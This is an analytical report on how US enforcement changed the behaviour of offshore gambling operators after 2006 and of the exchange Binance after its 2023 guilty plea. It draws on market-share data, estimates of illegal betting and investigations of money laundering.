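Laffey (2008), in *Risky Business*, traces online gambling from the first casino site in 1994 to revenues of $13 billion in 2005, half of them from the United States. The Justice Department held that the Wire Act, a 1961 law against taking sports bets by telephone, covered every kind of online gambling. American casino companies therefore stayed out and left the market to offshore start-ups.

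Prosecuting individual operators did little to shrink offshore betting. Jay Cohen, who ran World Sports Exchange from Antigua, returned to the United States to fight the charges against him and was imprisoned, but his company was still taking bets nearly a decade later. Steve Budin gave up his offshore sportsbook after an indictment in 1998. "Twenty companies opened up immediately and filled that void," he told the Washington Post in a report that the NZ Herald republished.

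From 2003 the Justice Department also pressed card issuers, and Citibank and American Express stopped handling gambling payments. Gamblers turned to electronic wallets such as Neteller, which took money from a card or bank account and passed it to the gambling site.

Congress put this pressure into law with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act. Its supporters attached it to a port-security bill in September 2006, and the Senate passed it without debate. The Act makes it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for an unlawful online bet, punishable by up to five years in prison. It does not punish the gambler. Other laws determine which bets are unlawful, though the Act exempts horse racing, fantasy sports and some other domestic gambling.

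The Act also required regulators to make banks and card networks block such payments, but banks did not have to comply until June 2010, so for its first few years the Act worked mainly by deterring companies. Even after that date, screening was difficult because Americans were writing about 40 billion cheques a year.

### Why the listed firms left and private ones stayed

The companies with the most to fear were listed on the London Stock Exchange. Between 2001 and 2006, 14 firms that served American gamblers listed there. The largest, PartyGaming, owned the poker site PartyPoker and was worth more than British Airways when it listed in 2005. Listing brought in capital and reassured customers, but it also required companies to publish accounts, name their directors and follow rules that the exchange could enforce.

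| Company | US share of revenue, 2006 | Value, June 2006 (£ million) | Value, June 2007 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartyGaming | 71% | 4,620 | 1,265 |
| Sportingbet | 57% | 1,646 | 247 |
| Playtech | 38% | 730 | 836 |
| Neteller | 85% | 710 | Trading suspended |
| BetOnSports | 95% | 133 | Closed |

Before the Act, these firms had told investors that American law was unclear, and Sportingbet's prospectus warned that some of its business might break federal law. Once Congress passed the Act, they could no longer rely on that uncertainty, and Laffey argues that serving Americans had become incompatible with a London listing. The listed firms announced that they were leaving the American market. PartyGaming lost 58% of its value in a day, and the combined value of the 14 firms fell from £9.5 billion in June 2006 to about £3 billion a year later. Playtech, which depended least on Americans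 among the firms that published how much they did, gained value.

The new law was only one of the threats these companies faced. On 14 July 2006 the chief executive of BetOnSports told shareholders that the chance of successful legislation was "remote". Federal agents arrested him at a Texas airport two days later, and police in New York arrested Sportingbet's chairman that September. The arrests gave other directors a personal reason to leave the US market, so we can't attribute the whole retreat to the Act. Leaving also didn't protect companies from penalties for their earlier business with Americans. In 2009 PartyGaming agreed to pay the US government $105 million over that business, and one of its founders had already pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $300 million.

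The owners of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker, Absolute Poker and UltimateBet had no outside shareholders or stock exchange to answer to, and they kept taking American players. American traffic to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month after the Act, according to comScore, but by June 2007 comScore was reporting large increases in American traffic to PokerStars, Full Tilt and UltimateBet. These figures are among the better ones for this market because comScore sold web statistics to all kinds of business and had no obvious stake in gambling policy. They do not show what share of the departing firms' customers moved to the remaining sites, which would require knowing those firms' share of American traffic and how many of their customers stopped playing.

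Laffey's conclusion that prohibition does not work goes further than his evidence. His figures show that many Americans continued to gamble and that private firms gained customers, but he gives no total for American gambling after the first month.

Not every private firm stayed. Pinnacle, a large private bookmaker in Curaçao, left the United States soon after the Act. Its chief executive had recently been named in an indictment over $250 million in bets at a previous employer, so she had more at stake personally than most owners of private sites.

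The companies that stayed were finding it harder to get paid. Federal agents arrested Neteller's two founders in January 2007, and the company left the American market within days. In 2009 prosecutors froze about $34 million that payment companies were holding for some 27,000 poker players. The poker sites covered the players' losses and found new intermediaries, some of which lied to banks about what the payments were for.

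### The indictments of April 2011

On 15 April 2011, which poker players call Black Friday, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against 11 people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, the people who had arranged their payments and an executive of a small Utah bank. Prosecutors charged them variously with breaking the 2006 Act, running illegal gambling businesses, bank fraud and money laundering. They also seized five web addresses, obtained orders against about 75 bank accounts in 14 countries and sued the companies for $3 billion.

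The fraud charges arose from the companies' attempts to get round the banks. According to the indictment, intermediaries set up sham online shops that claimed to sell jewellery or golf balls, so that card companies would see purchases instead of poker deposits. When banks detected this, some defendants approached banks short of capital. SunFirst Bank in Utah allegedly agreed to handle poker payments in return for a $10 million investment. Lawyers could argue about whether poker was a game of chance under the gambling laws, but lying to a bank was a crime either way and carried a much longer maximum sentence. The 2006 Act therefore exposed these companies to more than its own five-year penalty, because staying in business now meant deceiving banks.

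PokerScout, a website that counts players at the tables, estimated that worldwide traffic fell 22% within days of the indictments. Economists at the University of Hamburg had estimated that Americans made up about a quarter of the world's online poker players beforehand. If both figures are roughly right, most American players stopped at once. After the raid on kino.to, by contrast, about two-thirds of the site's visits moved elsewhere.

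Two features of poker probably explain the difference. Many players could not have moved immediately because their money was stuck with the three companies. A poker player also needs opponents at the same stakes at the same hour, and PokerStars and Full Tilt had most of them, whereas a film viewer needs only one working link.

Merge and Bodog, two smaller networks that still accepted Americans, gained players in the weeks that followed. Neither they nor any later site that took Americans without a licence came close to the size of PokerStars or Full Tilt. Licensed online poker began in Nevada, New Jersey and Delaware in 2013, and PokerStars returned to New Jersey with a licence in 2016, after its founders had sold it.

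It's hard to say how much Americans played in the years between. Bodog made its tables anonymous late in 2011, which made it harder for outsiders to track individual players. Poker was also becoming less popular by then, so some of the players who never came back might have stopped anyway.

### What happened to players' money

Users of a poker site may lose their savings when it closes, while users of a pirate film site lose a free service. The table shows how long Americans waited for their balances after each company stopped serving them.

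| Company | Stopped serving Americans | What happened to their balances |
|---|---|---|
| PartyGaming | October 2006 | Players could withdraw them as usual |
| Neteller | January 2007 | Company began returning $94 million that July |
| PokerStars | April 2011 | Company repaid more than $100 million, mostly within weeks |
| Full Tilt | April 2011 | Government began repaying players in February 2014 |
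| Absolute Poker and UltimateBet | 2011 | Government began repaying players in late 2017 |

PokerStars could pay players quickly because, unlike Full Tilt, it had kept their money separate from its own. According to the Justice Department, on 31 March 2011 Full Tilt owed players around the world about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank. Its owners had received more than $440 million over the previous four years. Preet Bharara, the US attorney in Manhattan, called Full Tilt a global Ponzi scheme.

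Part of the shortfall came from the pressure on payment intermediaries. As they failed, Full Tilt could no longer collect deposits from many Americans' bank accounts. It credited the players anyway to keep them playing, and they lost those credits to other players who expected to withdraw them as cash. By the government's account, Full Tilt never received about $130 million of these deposits. Most of the blame still lies with the owners, who kept paying themselves, but the policy meant to protect Americans from offshore gambling also made the site riskier for those who used it.

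Full Tilt held a licence from Alderney, a small island in the English Channel that had also licensed the listed firm Sportingbet, but the licence did not protect Full Tilt's customers. Alderney suspended it on 29 June 2011, more than two months after the indictment. Sportingbet had published accounts that investors and journalists could read, whereas Full Tilt's customers had only the company's assurances.

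In July 2012 PokerStars settled the government's civil case without admitting wrongdoing, took over its failed rival Full Tilt and agreed to repay Full Tilt's customers outside the United States. It also forfeited $547 million to the American government, which used part of the money to repay Full Tilt's American customers and later those of Absolute Poker. Most of these customers might have recovered nothing if the government had not had one solvent defendant it could reach.

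Players at Absolute Poker and UltimateBet had already lost money to insiders who used accounts that showed them their opponents' cards. UltimateBet eventually refunded about $22 million. The cheating at UltimateBet began before the 2006 Act, so displacement did not cause it, but customers who moved there after the listed firms left had no way of knowing that insiders were cheating.

Offshore sports betting carried similar risks. In 2002 a Curaçao sportsbook reportedly closed rather than pay more than $3 million in Super Bowl winnings.

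### The letters to Bovada

Bodog, one of the networks that gained from the 2011 indictments, renamed its American business Bovada at the end of that year. Two months later, federal prosecutors in Maryland indicted Bodog and its founder and seized its old web address. Dan Brower, a former US attorney quoted in James's *FBI: Beware Illegal Offshore Betting, Casino Sites* (2025), recalled that nobody was arrested and that it took five years to get a misdemeanour plea and a large fine. Bovada meanwhile became one of the best-known offshore brands in the country.

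In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that had prevented most states from allowing sports betting. States began to license sportsbooks, which gave bettors a legal alternative of the kind that film viewers in Germany had lacked in 2011. In mid-2024 Michigan's gambling regulator sent Bovada's operator, Harp Media of Curaçao, a letter ordering it to stop serving the state, and Bovada complied. Other regulators copied the letter, and by August Bovada was leaving six states. The Michigan regulator's chief of staff told the Washington Post "I don't have a good answer for you" when asked why nobody had tried this years earlier.

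By the time Arizona joined in that November, Bovada had closed its site to users in 16 states and Washington DC, according to Legal Sports Report's *Arizona Sports Betting Market Latest To Bounce Bovada*. In IMGL Magazine in March 2026, the president of the American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos and sportsbooks, put the number at 17 states and Washington and called it proof that targeted pressure works.

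The letters can account for at most 14 of the 17 exits, because the total includes Nevada, New Jersey and Delaware, the first states to license online poker. Ifrah Law's *Bovada Poker Exits Regulated Markets* reports that Bovada's poker site had left those states years before the letters. The exits also seem to have nearly stopped after the first few months, since the published count rose by only one between November 2024 and March 2026. InGame reports that Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi sent orders to offshore sites including Bovada and BetOnline during 2025.

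All 16 states on the 2024 list had licensed online sports betting. Washington, by contrast, allows sports betting only on tribal land. Bovada ignored the Washington State Gambling Commission's first cease and desist notice, and the commission sent a second (*WSGC Issues Second Cease and Desist Notice to Bovada.lv*).

One likely reason is that Bovada lost less business by obeying in states where licensed apps had already taken many of its customers. A state that licenses sportsbooks also has a regulator with investigators, and companies that pay it taxes and complain about illegal rivals. About a third of Americans live in the 16 states and Washington DC, so Bovada could satisfy those regulators and keep serving the other two-thirds of the country, including California and Texas. The letters produced specific deterrence at almost no cost, against a company that few lawyers would have expected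 to obey, but mainly in places where Bovada had the least business left to lose.

### Where Bovada's customers went

Regulators had more trouble with the rest of the market, where Bovada's retreat evidently failed to deter dozens of offshore sites. The Illinois Gaming Board's *Cease and Desist Letters* lists orders sent on one day in February 2025 to sites including BetOnline, BetUS, Bookmaker and Heritage Sports. In October 2026 Michigan, which had started the campaign, sent letters to 33 more offshore sites, according to ReadWrite's *Offshore Gambling Sites Face Michigan Cease-and-Desist* (2026).

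Whether its customers followed it offshore is a separate question, and GeoComply's *Crackdowns pay off* (2025) is the closest thing to a test. GeoComply checks bettors' locations for licensed sportsbooks, including DraftKings, FanDuel and BetMGM. It compared five states that had acted against offshore operators (Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan and Tennessee) with five that had not (Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, North Carolina and Virginia). In August 2025, growth in active players over the previous year was 10% higher in the first group, and new account sign-ups were 39% higher.

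This simple difference-in-differences has several flaws. North Carolina opened its licensed market only in March 2024, so sign-ups there were probably still unusually high in August 2024, which would make the following year's growth look weak and the other group's look better by comparison. Bovada had left Michigan before August 2024, so the starting figure there already included any customers who switched straight away, and the comparison would miss them. GeoComply also gives no figures for individual states. Most importantly, it counted accounts at licensed sportsbooks, so a bettor who opened one account with FanDuel and another with BetOnline would appear as a success.

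The NZ Herald article describes someone who might do that. An accountant near Detroit left Bovada when Michigan licensed online betting in 2021, attracted by generous offers. He won so often that the licensed companies cut his betting limits, until BetMGM would accept no more than a penny on a baseball game. He went back to Bovada and said he would keep betting with other offshore sites. Large offshore bookmakers often welcome winning bettors because their bets help the company set better odds. A licensed service is a poor substitute for an offshore one if it turns away the customers who bet most.

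Licensed gambling companies must let customers ban themselves. Sam DeMello, a recovering compulsive gambler, told the Post that Bovada let him back in about three months after he tried to exclude himself, and that it offered him a bonus when he then asked it to close his account for good. If people like DeMello are more likely than casual bettors to keep using offshore sites, the harm per customer at the remaining sites may rise even as the number of customers falls.

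### How much gambling is still offshore

Almost every national figure comes from the AGA or from a company that sells services to the licensed industry. The AGA's members lose customers to offshore sites, so evidence of a large illegal market would help its case for enforcement and lower taxes. But the AGA also wants to show that legalisation is working, and a shrinking illegal share would support that.

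| What the estimate measures | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of online sports bets placed with unregulated operators | 56% in 2019, nearly 25% in 2023 | AGA |
| Share of sports bettors who use illegal sources | 10%, published in 2026 | AGA |
| Money staked illegally on sports each year | Nearly $64 billion in its 2022 study, $84 billion in its later one | AGA |
| Annual revenue of illegal online casinos | $18.6 billion, up nearly 38% since 2022 | AGA |
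| Illegal operators' share of all American gambling | 31.9% in 2025 | AGA |
| Illegal sportsbooks and online casinos aimed at Americans | Nearly 900 in 2024 | Yield Sec |

The figures conflict less than they seem to. A tenth of bettors could place a quarter of the bets if they bet more often than average. The 31.9% includes slot-like machines in American bars and shops, so it does not measure the offshore share. The same estimate, reported in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Casino lobby says illegal operators control one-third of U.S. gambling activity*, puts illegal operators' revenue at $53.9 billion and the money staked with them at $673.6 billion.

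The second number is much larger because it counts a dollar again each time it is bet. Someone who takes $100 to a slot machine that returns 96% of each bet, and plays until the money is gone, will bet $2,500 on average. Revenue, which is what gamblers lose, is the better measure of the business's size. Even officials quote these figures loosely. The Louisiana Gaming Control Board cited the AGA for an estimate that Americans illegally bet more than $500 million with offshore sites. That is less than a hundredth of the association's figure for sports alone, so the board probably wrote millions for billions.

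SoloAzar's *New AGA data highlights persistent impact of illegal gambling in US industry* explains that the AGA's 2025 estimate rests largely on a survey of 2,454 adults by The Innovation Group, a consultancy. If we assume that a fifth of those adults had bet on sports in the past year, one in ten bettors would be about 49 people. A national total in the tens of billions would then depend on what a few dozen people remembered of their gambling. Some of them would not have known that a site was illegal, since Bovada was among Google's top results for "online sportsbook" even in Connecticut, which has licensed apps.

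Comparing the offshore share of betting in states with and without licensed sportsbooks can also overstate how much licensing reduces offshore betting. Where a state licenses no online sportsbook, the offshore share is close to 100% by definition, because any online sportsbook that residents use is unlicensed. Suppose that residents of such a state place 100 bets a year offshore. Licensed apps then open and take 300 bets, of which 20 would otherwise have gone offshore. The offshore share falls from 100% to 21% (80 of 380 bets), but offshore betting falls by only a fifth. The other 280 licensed bets are new gambling.

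Something similar may have happened nationally. The AGA's estimate of the unregulated share of online sports bets more than halved between 2019 and 2023, but its estimate of the amount bet illegally on sports rose by about 31% between its 2022 study and the later one. Illegal online casinos grew slightly faster, by 38%, as one would expect if licensed alternatives matter, since only eight states license online casinos, but surveys of this size can't establish so small a difference. Licensing has given many bettors a lawful option, which the accountant in Detroit took for a while, but the figures do not show that it has reduced the money going offshore.

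The growth of prediction markets makes the effect of the orders against Bovada even harder to judge. Prediction markets such as Kalshi sell contracts that pay out if a particular team wins, and they are supervised by the federal commodities regulator instead of state gambling regulators. In *Written Testimony of Bill Miller*, Miller (2026), president of the AGA, whose members compete with Kalshi, told a Senate subcommittee that sports trading on Kalshi had grown from $227,000 in 2024 to most of the $47 billion traded there in the first months of 2026. If some of Bovada's former customers are now on Kalshi, they have moved to an accountable supplier, but one that accepts 18-year-olds in states where sportsbooks must turn away anyone under 21.

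### The request for federal help

A state can order Bovada to leave, but it cannot easily seize a foreign company's web address or bank accounts. On 4 August 2025, 50 attorneys general, from 46 states, Washington DC and three territories, asked the Justice Department to make such seizures. In their letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), they complained that federal action had been "extremely limited" since 2013. They put the amount staked illegally online at more than $400 billion a year, an estimate from the American Gaming Association (AGA). An AGA official quoted in Public Gaming's *AGA and State AGs Combat Sweepstakes and Offshore Gambling Sites* said the association had worked with the attorneys general's leadership and that the letter cited the 2011 poker seizures as a precedent. The letter actually describes the seizure in November 2011 of websites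 that sold counterfeit goods.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) replied on 10 September. It listed the powers it already had, including prosecution under the 2006 Act and seizure of assets, and noted that states could spend federal crime-fighting grants on the problem. It mentioned a "multi-phased strategy" but named no company and gave no dates. In December the FBI warned the public against using offshore sites.

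The federal cases made public in 2026 are against smaller operations. A Californian who ran a Costa Rica-based website for illegal bookmakers was sentenced to 27 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced to Prison for Evading Taxes*. In April, a grand jury in Indiana indicted 22 people over an alleged gambling ring that used extortion to collect debts (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Indiana, 2026). Prosecutors do not appear to have brought a case against Bovada or its main rivals by early December 2026. In May, nine months after the attorneys general wrote, Miller was still asking Congress to make the Justice Department prioritize such cases.

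The states have begun to file lawsuits as well as send letters. In November 2026 Utah, which allows no gambling, sued the companies behind Stake, a casino site that uses a sweepstakes format. The state alleges that Stake had run an illegal casino for its residents since 2022, according to ReadWrite's *Utah sues Stake four days after the site added the state* (2026). Florida had already brought its own suit. Stake had blocked users in Utah four days before the state sued, but this did not protect it from a claim over the previous four years, just as leaving in 2006 had not protected PartyGaming.

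## The criminal case against Binance

A cryptocurrency exchange holds its customers' money, as an online poker site does, and takes a small fee each time they trade with one another. Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in 2017, and it soon became the largest exchange in the world. In November 2023 the company and Zhao pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, in a deal that cost Binance $4.3 billion and let it stay open.

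### Why police care who holds an account

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows which address sent coins to which but does not name the people behind them. A thief can pass stolen coins through many addresses quickly, but eventually has to sell them to get ordinary money, and an exchange is a fast place to do it. An investigator who follows the coins to an exchange can find out who collected the money if the exchange checked its customers' names, home addresses and dates of birth, but not if it asked only for an email address.

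Exchanges are therefore chokepoints for money launderers. American law treats them as money transmitters, like Western Union. They must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions.

### What Binance admitted

For years Binance let people trade after giving only an email address, according to IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). It began requiring identity documents from everyone in August 2021 but let existing customers trade without them until May 2022. It never filed a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It should have reported well over 100,000 transactions, some linked to ransomware gangs and terrorist groups, according to IRS's *U.S. Treasury announces largest settlements in history* (2023).

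In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans, and it opened a separate exchange for them. But its executives planned how to keep the biggest American traders, whose orders made it easy for everyone else to find a buyer or seller. Staff helped these traders open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Binance also suggested that users hide their location with a VPN. Its software then matched Americans with customers in countries under US sanctions, and $898 million of those trades were with people in Iran.

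The $4.3 billion consisted of a $2.5 billion forfeiture and a $1.8 billion fine. Three other agencies also announced penalties, including $3.4 billion from FinCEN and $2.7 billion from the commodities regulator. The Justice Department credited about $1.8 billion towards those settlements, as Reed Smith's *Binance and Founder Changpeng Zhao Plead Guilty* explains, so adding up the announced penalties overstates what Binance had to pay.

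Even so, the $4.3 billion penalty was large compared with the more than $1.6 billion that Binance made from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. In Becker's model, a rival indifferent to risk would not commit the same crime if the chance of conviction were above about 37% (1.6 ÷ 4.3). The true threshold is higher, because American traders also helped Binance attract customers elsewhere.

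Binance agreed to leave the United States completely and to give two outside monitors access to its books and systems, one for three years under the Justice Department and one for five years under the Treasury. Zhao resigned as chief executive, paid a $50 million fine and later received a four-month prison sentence. American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines* describes the deal as designed to keep the company operating. Prosecutors were trying to make an unaccountable supplier accountable, as French police did with Telegram. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025, but the company's guilty plea still stands.

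### Two studies of how traders respond to regulators

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, report "almost entirely null results", with no systematic sign that traders left or entered countries after regulatory announcements, although critics of strict regulation often predict that it will drive traders abroad. They collected announcements from around the world, ranging from new licensing systems to actions against fraud and money laundering, and measured trading on several exchanges afterwards.

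Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 151 regulatory events from 2015 onwards, they found that prices, trading volumes and user numbers responded substantially. News of general bans, or of treating cryptocurrencies as securities (the legal category that covers shares), hurt markets most, followed by news of measures against money laundering. Markets rose strongly on news of laws written specifically for cryptocurrencies. Auer and Claessens infer that these markets depend on regulated banks and other institutions, which would give national regulators some power over a borderless technology.

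The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A price reflects what traders expect, so it can drop by a tenth in an hour while every customer stays on the same exchange. Feinstein and Werbach mainly looked for customers who moved. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Auer and Claessens also found changes in volume and user numbers. They also separated welcome news from unwelcome news, whereas a category such as "licensing" may contain both, and their effects would cancel out in an average.

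The studies agree about money laundering. Feinstein told Knowledge at Wharton that prices can fall when countries act against laundering, because some people who hold cryptocurrency for criminal reasons sell. He also said that traders moved from China to other markets after it imposed restrictions, although global prices and volumes did not change. This displacement shows that a study can find no effect across many countries even when many traders leave one of them.

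A null result may also just mean that the data are too noisy to show an effect. *Sentiment Without Structure* (2026) estimates that cryptocurrency prices fell by an average of 11.1% after enforcement actions, relative to what wider market movements would imply. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 31% to a rise of 10.7%. It includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of nearly a third. Both older studies appeared before the Binance case, so neither covers a criminal conviction of the largest exchange.

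### Binance's falling share of trading

Binance's share of spot trading (buying and selling coins themselves rather than contracts on their future price) fell steeply between its peak and early 2026. The figures below come from different data firms and do not all cover the same exchanges.

| What the figure measures | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin spot trading worldwide | 77% at its peak | 27% in February 2026 |
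| Spot trading in all tokens | 52% | 32% in February 2026 |
| Spot trading on the ten largest exchanges | 38.7% in the second quarter of 2026 | 42.7% in the third quarter |
| Trading around the October 2026 hack | about 48% before it | 42% in the week after |

The first two rows come from Bloomberg Law's *Binance’s Grip on Crypto Loosens as Market Crash Rattles Faith* (2026), which cites the data firm Kaiko. The fall from 77% to 27% is a poor measure of the guilty plea's effect because the peak was unusual. Binance's share of bitcoin trading had risen because the rival exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and because Binance charged no fees on its main bitcoin trades from July 2022 to March 2023. The fee offer had ended for most of those trades eight months before the plea. Binance's share of trading in all tokens, which the offer distorted less, fell by 20 points, compared with 50 for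 bitcoin.

The timing also suggests that the plea was not the main cause. Binance's share was 27% more than two years after the plea and four months after Zhao's pardon. In between, during a crash on 10 October 2025, the value of open cryptocurrency derivatives contracts fell by the largest amount ever recorded in a day. CoinDesk Data's *Exchange Review October 2025* (2025) found that CME, a regulated Chicago exchange, had then overtaken Binance, with 23.2% of these contracts against 18.8%. Binance's share of spot trading recovered during 2026, while its guilty plea was still in force. Binance must have lost some business when it lost its American customers, but nobody has published a comparison that separates this from the other causes.

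Binance's trading volume seems to have grown in the two years after its conviction, even though its market share fell. It handled about $18.4 trillion of trading in 2023, roughly half the total on the largest exchanges. CryptoQuant's *Annual Exchange Leader Report* (2026) counts $25 trillion in derivatives alone on Binance in 2025, up 20% on the year before. The two totals come from different firms, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain it. In the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, Binance's share rose while its volume fell. EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026) reports that spot trading on the top ten exchanges fell from $1.93 trillion to $1.65 trillion, which implies a fall of about 6% in Binance's own spot volume.

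Customers left much faster after a theft. On 29 October 2026 North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance. Once it reopened withdrawals, customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion, about 3% of its assets, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The exchange OKX gained three points of market share in a week, and the American exchange Coinbase gained just over half a point. Deposits overtook withdrawals again within days. Customers seem to care more about losing their money than about their exchange's criminal record.

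Some of the trading that Binance lost between 2023 and early 2026 went to highly accountable suppliers such as CME. Some went to MEXC, which says in a press release, citing the data firm CoinGecko, that its share rose from 5% at the start of 2024 to 9% in 2026. A later MEXC release has a dateline in the Comoros, an island country in the Indian Ocean. Traders in derivatives could also use Hyperliquid, where software on a blockchain arranges the trades and users do not have to prove who they are. CoinGecko's *2026 Q2 Crypto Industry Report* (2026) ranks it second to Binance in perpetual futures, contracts that bet on a price without an end date, with $9.3 billion of open positions against Binance's $22.1 billion. Nobody knows how much of that business would otherwise have been on Binance.

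### Whether illicit money left Binance

The case was meant to keep criminal money out of Binance, which market share does not measure. In November 2025 Binance said it had cut its "direct exposure" to illicit money by at least 96% since early 2023. It also said that only 0.007% of its transaction volume in June 2025 was directly linked to wallets associated with crime, and that this was the lowest rate among the big exchanges.

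Binance had done the calculation itself with data from two tracing firms, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, and both firms distanced themselves from it. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that the Chainalysis-based figures left out ransomware and money stolen in hacks. TRM said its figure also omitted hacks, and that its analysis had not compared Binance with other exchanges. Binance replied that firms define these categories differently, and that even the limited figures showed a large improvement.

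Counting only "direct" transfers leaves out more than the missing categories do, because it covers only money sent straight from an address already known to be criminal. If a thief sends stolen coins to a new address and from there to Binance, the second transfer does not count. Some of the 96% could therefore be launderers adding a step. Tracing firms also identify more criminal addresses over time, so recent months tend to look cleaner at first than they will later. At Binance's 2023 pace of trading, even 0.007% would be about $107 million a month.

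ICIJ's own investigation, *The Coin Laundry*, gives an idea of what remained. Reporters followed payments from three addresses belonging to Huione Group, a Cambodian financial firm that Chinese crime gangs used to launder the proceeds of scams and human trafficking. ICIJ found that between July 2024 and July 2025, while two monitors were supervising Binance, at least $408 million went from these addresses to Binance customer accounts, about $1 million a day. Some of this money may have been legitimate, since some of Huione's customers may have been honest. Binance says it cannot block incoming transfers, but an exchange can freeze the money once it arrives.

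ICIJ's result does not disprove Binance's claim, because the investigation covers money from only one source after the plea and has no earlier figure. Binance could have removed most of its criminal business and still accepted $1 million a day from Huione.

A leak to the Financial Times, summarised in TechRepublic's *Binance Let Suspicious Crypto Accounts Operate After 2023 US Plea Deal* (2025), allows a partial comparison of activity before and after the plea. Thirteen suspicious accounts moved $1.7 billion, including $114 million after the plea. One belonged to a 25-year-old Venezuelan woman who received $117 million in two years and changed her linked payment details 647 times. If the records run from the start of 2021 to late 2025, the accounts moved about $45 million a month before the plea and $5 million a month after it.

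That is a drop of about 90%, close to Binance's own figure. But it probably exaggerates the improvement, because these accounts were chosen for looking suspicious, and launderers abandon old accounts and open new ones. Binance said that none of the wallets in the report were under sanctions at the time of the transfers. The leak is better evidence that Binance's controls were still failing than of how much they had improved.

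Identity checks can also fail to show who is using an account. Binance gave police in Minnesota its file on a 24-year-old woman from a village in Myanmar whose account had moved $2 million in nine months. Erin West, a former prosecutor, thought it was probably a "money mule" account, one that criminals open in someone else's name. Before 2021 Binance might have had only an email address for the account. It now had a name and a photograph, but probably not those of the person using it.

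### Where the money went

Much of the illicit money that ICIJ traced stayed on the big exchanges. Huione's payments reached OKX as well as Binance. A Russian launderer working for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at HTX, and accounts at Coinbase supplied most of the $700,000 that went to a Binance address linked to the Sinaloa drug cartel. In most of the 45 scam cases that ICIJ and its partners examined, the victims' money ended up at major exchanges. These cases are not a representative sample, but launderers have good reason to use the largest markets, where a big sale attracts less attention and moves the price less.

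The route changed to include services such as THORChain, which exchange one cryptocurrency for another automatically, with no identity checks. After North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they used THORChain to turn stolen ether into bitcoin. Over ten days, five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million of ether from THORChain. There is no evidence that the hackers controlled those accounts, and THORChain said they appeared to belong to traders who could not see where the coins had come from. But the swaps required someone to buy the ether, and many of the buyers evidently used Binance.

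John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas who studies these flows, told ICIJ that most exchanges treat money as clean once it comes out of a swap. This is displacement by method, in which the launderer adds an unaccountable service before returning to the accountable exchange. Others did the same with mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide their origin. The extra step makes the money harder for police to trace and reduces the exchange's direct exposure. Cash desks and couriers, which ICIJ also investigated, exchange cryptocurrency for cash and can avoid exchanges entirely, but nobody has measured whether they grew because of the Binance case.

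Keeping Binance open preserved some cooperation. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that after the October theft, American agencies helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, nearly half of what the hackers took. But Binance was the victim this time and had a strong reason to help, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how readily it assists when its own customers are the suspects.

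### How other exchanges behaved

The United States also prosecuted two of Binance's rivals, OKX and KuCoin. KuCoin pleaded guilty in January 2025 and agreed to pay nearly $300 million and leave the American market for at least two years. OKX pleaded guilty a month later to operating an illegal money transmitter and agreed to hire a compliance consultant. Prosecutors were presumably punishing conduct that went back years, so the pleas do not show that the Binance case failed to deter either company.

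OKX's later conduct is more informative. ICIJ found that OKX customers received at least $226 million from Huione after the plea, more than $161 million of it after 1 May 2025, when the Treasury named Huione a "primary money laundering" concern. If both counts end in July, the daily flow roughly doubled after the warning, from about $1 million to $2 million, possibly because Huione's customers were hurrying to get their money out. OKX says it had already restricted some accounts, but it stopped all dealings with Huione only after the Treasury finalised its ban in October, by which time ICIJ had also sent it detailed questions. OKX changed course in response to a ban that named Huione, after its own conviction and Binance's had failed to make it do so.

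KuCoin's customers seem to have been as unconcerned as Binance's. KuCoin pleaded guilty in 2025, and according to its own publicity, the research firm TokenInsight ranked it among the top three exchanges for growth in market share that year (KuCoin, 2026). CryptoQuant also lists KuCoin among the three leaders in bitcoin spot growth in 2025.

General deterrence is easier to see among exchanges that depend on the American market. Feinstein and Werbach note in *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020) that such exchanges sometimes avoid listing certain tokens, presumably because a regulator might call them unregistered securities. MEXC, by contrast, says it listed 1,333 new tokens in a year, more than any other large exchange. Caution at home may therefore send Americans who want obscure tokens to less accountable offshore sellers.

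### The American retreat of 2025

The threat of enforcement against these companies weakened sharply in 2025. Regulators dropped civil lawsuits against Binance, Coinbase and Kraken, and the administration abandoned enforcement actions against more than a dozen cryptocurrency firms in all. Trump pardoned Zhao and three founders of the exchange BitMEX. The Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency unit and said it would pursue criminals who used exchanges, but not the exchanges themselves.

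Binance appears to have responded to the retreat in enforcement. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that its staff were discussing changes to its money-laundering controls that some employees saw as loosening them. Bloomberg reported in September that the company was close to a deal with the Justice Department to end one monitor's work early. The retreat alone cannot explain Huione's payments, because ICIJ's count begins in July 2024, under the previous administration, and the daily average stayed much the same.

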